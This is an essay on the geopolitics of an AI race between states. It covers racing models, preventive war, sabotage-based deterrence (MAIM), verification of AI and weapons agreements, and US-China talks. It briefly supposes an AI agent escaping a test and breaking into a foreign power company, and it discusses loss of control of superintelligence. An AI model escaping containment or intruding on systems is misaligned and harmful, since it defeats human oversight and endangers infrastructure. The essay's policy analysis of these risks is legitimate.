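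An unequal race can turn out differently. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both paused, and C is 2. The leader is so likely to win that it pauses even if the other state races. The trailing state can raise its chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent by racing, so it takes the risk. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's hope that a large lead would leave time for safety, because the leader might use the time well while its rival became more reckless.

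The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If winning brings only 70 percent of the maximum advantage, a mutual pause becomes stable at a C of about 0.8. If racing carries a 5 percent risk instead of 15 percent, the threshold rises to about 2.9, even though the model then also gives the racing state a smaller speed boost.

The model also assumes favorable terms for a pause. A state that pauses can still build superintelligence before its rival, with no risk of losing control. A real moratorium might delay the technology without making it completely safe, and a state would then have less reason to accept one.

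Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite warnings from researchers, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that several governments created in 2023 and 2024. This is weak evidence about the government beliefs that matter in the model. The polls covered the public, mainly in the United States, and the Trump administration revoked one of the paper's examples, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, in January 2025. Two of the paper's co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Their affiliation is a reason to check the paper's choice of evidence, though not to reject its mathematics.

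*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. It accepts, as advocates of racing must, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. It argues that both conditions make racing more dangerous.

An AI powerful enough to defeat a major military would also be a mortal threat to its owner if it escaped control. Critics of racing also think that very rapid progress would make such a system harder to control, and that whoever commanded it could become too powerful for democratic institutions to restrain.

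Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if they expected others to. Their argument is strong against someone who wants to race purely for safety, but weaker against a government that wants dominance for its own sake, because they model states as mainly wanting to survive. They also take no position on how likely loss of control is, so a government that thinks the risk is tiny could accept nearly all of their reasoning and still prefer to win the race.

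### Why a state might attack before its rival finishes

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon explained the logic in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. A rising state may want to promise that it won't abuse its future strength, but its rival can't make it keep the promise.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, such as control of a territory. Each would win a war today half the time, and the fighting would do 20 worth of damage to each, so war is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to either side. One of them will soon have AGI, after which its rival would win only 10 percent of the time. War would then be worth −10 to the rival, which would have to accept almost any terms. The rising state could offer the rival 40 to stay peaceful, and both would be better off than if they fought now. But once the rising state has AGI, it can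 take the 40 back. The rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has an even chance.

If nuclear weapons raise each side's loss from war to 80, fighting today is worth −30, which is worse than losing the whole dispute. This reasoning no longer holds if the declining state thinks it could lose its independence as well as the territory. It is also less reassuring if leaders believe they can keep the war small.

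Katzke and Futerman think a state might believe it could stop a rival's AI development without the rival responding with its full arsenal. The state could target data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. Leaders may be more willing to order an attack if it seems less likely to cause a nuclear war.

They argue that a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, can't see the project, or expect to win themselves. In the last case the race is close, which gives both sides a reason to skip precautions. A wider lead may ease that pressure, but it gives the losing side a reason to attack.

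Rendall and colleagues doubt that a preventive war over AI is likely at present. Officials may not take superintelligence seriously, and an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless.

They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles removed from Cuba. Taiwan could also make an AI crisis more dangerous, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. A government that feared falling behind might care more about who controlled the island's chip factories, even if it never planned to attack a data centre.

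Rivals could also fight because they misjudge each other's AI. Even published tests are an imprecise guide to what it can do in war. Rendall and colleagues add that one side may have secretly broken into the other's networks. The victim would enter a crisis believing its weapons worked, while the intruder expected them to fail. Both governments could then think they were likely to win.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are more careful when they know less about capabilities, but they can't attack each other. Here, where governments can, the same ignorance makes war more likely. A policy of secrecy intended to slow a race could therefore also hide information that would have discouraged an attack.

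A race could also make any crisis harder to manage by pushing armed forces to automate more decisions. If leaders feared that a rival's AI could find their submarines, they might put nuclear forces on higher alert or give local commanders more authority to launch. Those steps would protect against a surprise attack but leave less time to recognise a false alarm. The fear would have these effects even if it were unfounded.

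### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of attack to prevent a race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI. They call the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed.

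Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on the power or cooling of its data centre, and finally bomb the data centre. A government that expects this response has less reason to make the bid.

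Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that AI powers are already in this position. They want governments to make the position more stable by explaining in advance how they would respond and by building large data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also suggest inspections, which could show rivals that a project is not a bid for dominance.

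The threat of sabotage works only if several steps succeed. Suppose a rival has a 70 percent chance of noticing the project in time, a 60 percent chance of deciding to act and a 50 percent chance of stopping it. The overall chance of success is then only 21 percent, which might not deter a government that expects to dominate the world if it wins. If the rival can make three independent attempts, each with a 50 percent chance, the overall chance rises to about 37 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show that repeated sabotage can't make up for poor detection or an unwillingness to act.

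Detecting a rival's dangerous AI project would be a serious difficulty. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, from April 2025, that states would have much less insight into each other's AI projects than nuclear powers have into a missile attack. Satellite photographs can't show whether a data centre is serving customers or training a model that improves itself. Spies could help, particularly while company security is poor. But better security, which many people want for other reasons, would make it harder for a rival to confirm that nothing dangerous was happening.

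Governments also have to decide what they are trying to prevent. A missile launch is a fairly clear event, but AI takes over AI research gradually. If the red line is fully automated research, a rival may notice only when it has a few weeks left to respond. If the line is much earlier, it may cover ordinary commercial work that no government wants to stop. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes up this problem and examines what would have to change for the proposal to meet the conditions for deterrence.

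Escalation is the most dangerous problem. Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate after an attack, and it succeeds when nobody attacks. MAIM would require a state to strike first, in peacetime, against a project its owner may describe as medical research. The owner might retaliate against data centres, power stations or satellites. It might also mistake an ordinary equipment failure for sabotage. RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr have also questioned how well MAIM would preserve stability.

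Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the proposal later in 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Their main reply is that critics should compare deterrence with the available alternatives, such as an unrestrained race or a treaty that states may not trust. They also argue that deterrence can work without perfect information or exact red lines. A government may hold back because it can't be sure what its rival will tolerate.

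A vague red line can deter a government from approaching it, but the government may also cross it by accident. Ambiguity seems more useful for discouraging a large, obvious bid for dominance than for managing companies that improve their models every few months.

The record of sabotage is also mixed. Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010 without starting a war, but Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. Similar attacks might delay an AI project by months, which could help if governments used the time to negotiate. Otherwise, the project could resume with better protection and a more hostile owner.

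*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests a more defensive approach, in which the United States makes its AI systems and infrastructure more resilient and develops ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whether or not it wins the race. A country that expects to survive a rival's lead has less reason to attack early or to skip precautions. The strategy would help least against a sudden and overwhelming superintelligence, but most of the dangers of the race could arise well before one exists.

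## Whether rival states could agree to hold back

Sabotage and resilience can help a state cope with a rival that won't stop, but an agreement to hold back would be cheaper and safer if both sides kept it. In some models of racing, restraint can be stable when each side trusts the other. Skeptics reply that rivals have no basis for trust when it comes to AI, because nobody can check what a rival's software does.

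The strength of that reply depends on what the agreement would limit. States might limit weapons that choose their own targets, the use of AI in nuclear command, or the development of AGI, and a state that cheated would gain something very different in each case.

### Why missiles are easier to check than software

The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011, shows what inspectors need. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and gave the other a list of every missile's location and unique number. Inspectors could arrive at a base at short notice, pick a missile and count its warheads. The warheads stayed under covers, so inspectors learned how many there were but little about their design. A country that wanted a hundred extra missiles would have needed a factory, crews and launchers, and satellites would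 probably have noticed some of that. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor (Hilotin, 2026, *'No winners in nuclear war'*).

Software is much harder to inspect. Copying it takes seconds and needs no factory. Two drones that look identical can carry different programs, one that waits for an operator's approval and one that doesn't. An inspector would have to examine the code to tell them apart, and the owner could change the program after the inspector left. The code would also show an enemy how to deceive the drone, so few armed forces would let an inspector see it.

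| What states might limit | What others could check | What a cheater would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Numbers and types of drones, and records of past attacks | Weapons that keep fighting when radio links fail |
| AI in nuclear command | Almost nothing | A slightly faster launch, with more risk of launching by mistake |
| Development of AGI | Large data centres, chips and electricity use | Possibly a large military lead |

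### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

One way around the software problem is to check attacks after they happen. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces keep a record of every attack, including the sensor data and the operator's order. A computer would turn each record into a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record. The state would give the code to an international body and keep the record secret. If investigators later questioned an attack, the state would have to produce a record that matched the code.

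This would make it hard to invent an operator's approval after a strike went wrong. It wouldn't show whether the operator had thought about the target, and a state losing a war might stop sending the codes.

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, but they haven't agreed on binding rules. Members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating a binding ban or restrictions, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

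The talks ended after 4 a.m. on November 21. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure had forced several formal meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week. Ukraine's defence depends heavily on drones, yet it was among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

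The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop "an instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). No state has to give up, change or declare any weapon in the meantime. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Such rules could still allow a ship's automatic gun that shoots at missiles.

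Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have a majority but not a consensus. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Some observers and former officers think states should be ready to try a process outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Governments agreed treaties that way on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and most countries joined the landmine treaty. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both, and in 2025 five European countries worried about Russia moved to leave the landmine treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise restrain mainly the countries that feel safe enough to sign it.

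### Declarations on military AI

Political declarations are easier to agree on than treaties because they aren't legally binding. The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, though not China or Russia. The endorsing states promise, among other things, to review new weapons for legality, test them, train their users and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The United States gave up very little, since the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already requires most of this.

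Separate summits on responsible military AI have each produced a document for countries to endorse voluntarily. China and about 60 other countries endorsed the one from The Hague in 2023, but China did not endorse the one from Seoul in 2024. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, signed its document, and neither the United States nor China did. The voluntary approach therefore seems to be losing support among the states whose restraint would matter most.

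### Human control of nuclear weapons

Several states have made promises about nuclear weapons, also without inspections. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to a decision to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. An early version of the American declaration on military AI contained a similar promise, but the final version did not.

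Nobody can verify a promise not to let software order a nuclear launch, because a state that let foreigners examine its launch systems would be showing them how to disable those systems. But a state that broke the promise would gain very little. Letting software order a launch might save a few minutes, but a software fault could then start a nuclear war, and a leader would be giving up the most important decision in the country. Governments therefore have good reasons to keep the promise even if they distrust everyone else.

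States have weaker reasons to keep AI out of the steps that lead up to a nuclear launch decision. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to let a few duty officers order retaliation if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost. Machines would have supplied most of the information those officers had. Similarly, a president today could make the final decision based on an AI system's warning and its ranked list of responses. Faster warning has military value, so states have more incentive to automate it, and the brief promise by Biden and Xi doesn't address it.

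### Limits on AGI development

An agreement on AGI would probably have to limit hardware, because outsiders can see a very large data centre even if they can't see what its computers are doing. The 1972 missile-defence treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is a precedent. It restricted where each could place large early-warning radars, which took years to build and were visible to satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a forbidden one near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space, and the two sides argued about its purpose until Moscow admitted the violation in 1989.

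Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* suggested a way to check what AI chips are being used for. Each chip would regularly save a hash of the model it was working on, and its owner would keep records of every large training run. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read their hashes and ask the owner for records of the training that produced them. They would then rerun small parts of that training to check that the records were genuine. Hashes that matched no recorded training would suggest a hidden project.

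Suppose a hidden project used a share f of all of a country's registered chips. Inspectors who checked n of the registered chips at random would find at least one of the project's chips with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. If f is 1 percent, checking 300 chips gives about a 95 percent chance, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. If f is 0.1 percent, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

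The scheme needs a nearly complete register, so smuggled or unregistered chips would be a serious gap. It also weakens as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 160,000 processors today would need about 7,000 in three years. The limit would have to keep falling, and eventually it would cover much ordinary business computing.

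The gain from cheating is hardest to judge in an agreement on AGI. If the first AGI brought complete dominance, a state might not accept even a small chance that a rival had an undetected project. James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. If so, a state could tolerate some cheating and respond when it found out.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but they have not published any limits on it. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both announced a dialogue on its risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American text, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it next to the Chinese one. The two are nearly identical, except that the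 Americans write "SI" for super intelligence where the Chinese write "AI", and neither restricts a model or a weapon.

A channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company. Beijing might mistake this for an attack, and Washington would need a quick way to explain. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo thinks both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Without such reporting, an American official answering a call from Beijing might know less about the escaped agent than the caller. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks whether the text defines an "incident".

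Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and the American and Chinese accounts of what they said about AI differ (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that people should "always be involved" when AI makes a military decision, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

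If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But it does not define "major", and a person who only supervises a weapon is arguably "involved". The understanding is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's new targeting manual, which says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). As of early December, no text appears to be public. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the United States had tightened China's access to AI technology only days before the summit. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI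 "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

In Shenzhen the two leaders also joined Vladimir Putin in declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

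Such statements sometimes come before real limits. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used the same words in 1985 and two years later signed a treaty that eliminated a whole category of missiles, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. But their governments were already negotiating about weapons when they made the statement, whereas China still rejects three-way talks on cutting nuclear arsenals.

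### Calls to slow down, and the Pentagon's answer

Some pressure for restraint comes from the companies building frontier models. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. According to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported his call for a slowdown, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not.

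The Pentagon answered within days that slowing down would give America's adversaries an opening. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink called AI a race that the United States must not lose. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, objected that an AI that breaks into computer systems is as dangerous to the Pentagon as to anyone else, and that the department had avoided examining the risk.

Meink's argument is strong against a slowdown by American companies alone. By some measures their lead is only a few months, so a long pause could let Chinese companies overtake them. The argument is much weaker against a slowdown that includes China, and it hardly applies to outside evaluators, who could study a model without delaying it much. Supporters of a slowdown still have to explain how Washington would know that Chinese laboratories had joined it. They also have commercial interests, since an agreed pace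 could protect today's leading companies from competitors trying to catch up.

### An "AI cartel" in place of arms control

In their paper for Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for traditional arms control. Its civilian and military versions look almost the same, and it is used so widely in the economy and the armed forces that any inspection thorough enough to find cheating would expose unrelated secrets. Nuclear energy is easier to inspect, because an inspector at a power station learns little about the country's tanks or its car industry. They therefore expect an international inspectorate for AI models, like the one for nuclear energy, to fail.

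One proposal is a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise. Members would put digital watermarks in military AI systems, run the systems on special chips or separate networks, and design them so that auditors could follow their reasoning. Members would supply advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the same standards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, similarly requires buyers of civilian nuclear technology to accept inspections.

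Rockets show that policy can create differences between the military and civilian forms of a technology. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while space launchers stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. The two became easy to tell apart, although neither government made these choices for the sake of arms control.

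Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join an agreement mainly to avoid losing business. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year.

Vaynman and Volpe say the proposed cartel could work only if a secret lead would be short and the first state with AGI couldn't use it to eliminate its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the first state to gain that kind of power. So the cartel might calm a competition over AI-equipped weapons, but it offers little to a government that believes AGI will be decisive. The Pentagon is also moving away from such an arrangement, since Hegseth's 30-day rule brings ordinary commercial models onto military networks and makes military and civilian AI more alike.

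### The ban on biological weapons as a test

Biology, like AI, has both civilian and military uses, and a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, yet it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

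Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss real cheating while learning the secrets of its biodefence laboratories and drug companies. This objection is very close to Vaynman and Volpe's account of the dead zone, so the case supports their diagnosis.

The Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is evidence against relying on watermarks and special hardware to police an AI agreement. These identify only the systems that a state chooses to mark, and Moscow would not have marked Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons program. The Soviet Union, a founding member of the convention, also had its own scientists and factories, so other members could not have stopped it by refusing to sell it equipment.

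Clubs of supplier countries have been more useful for restricting outsiders than for policing their own members. Since 1985 the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries, has coordinated controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. These controls make a new programme slower and more expensive for a country that has to import them. An AI cartel that included the United States and China would probably work the same way: it could make advanced military AI harder for other countries to get, but it would be much less able to catch either of those two cheating.
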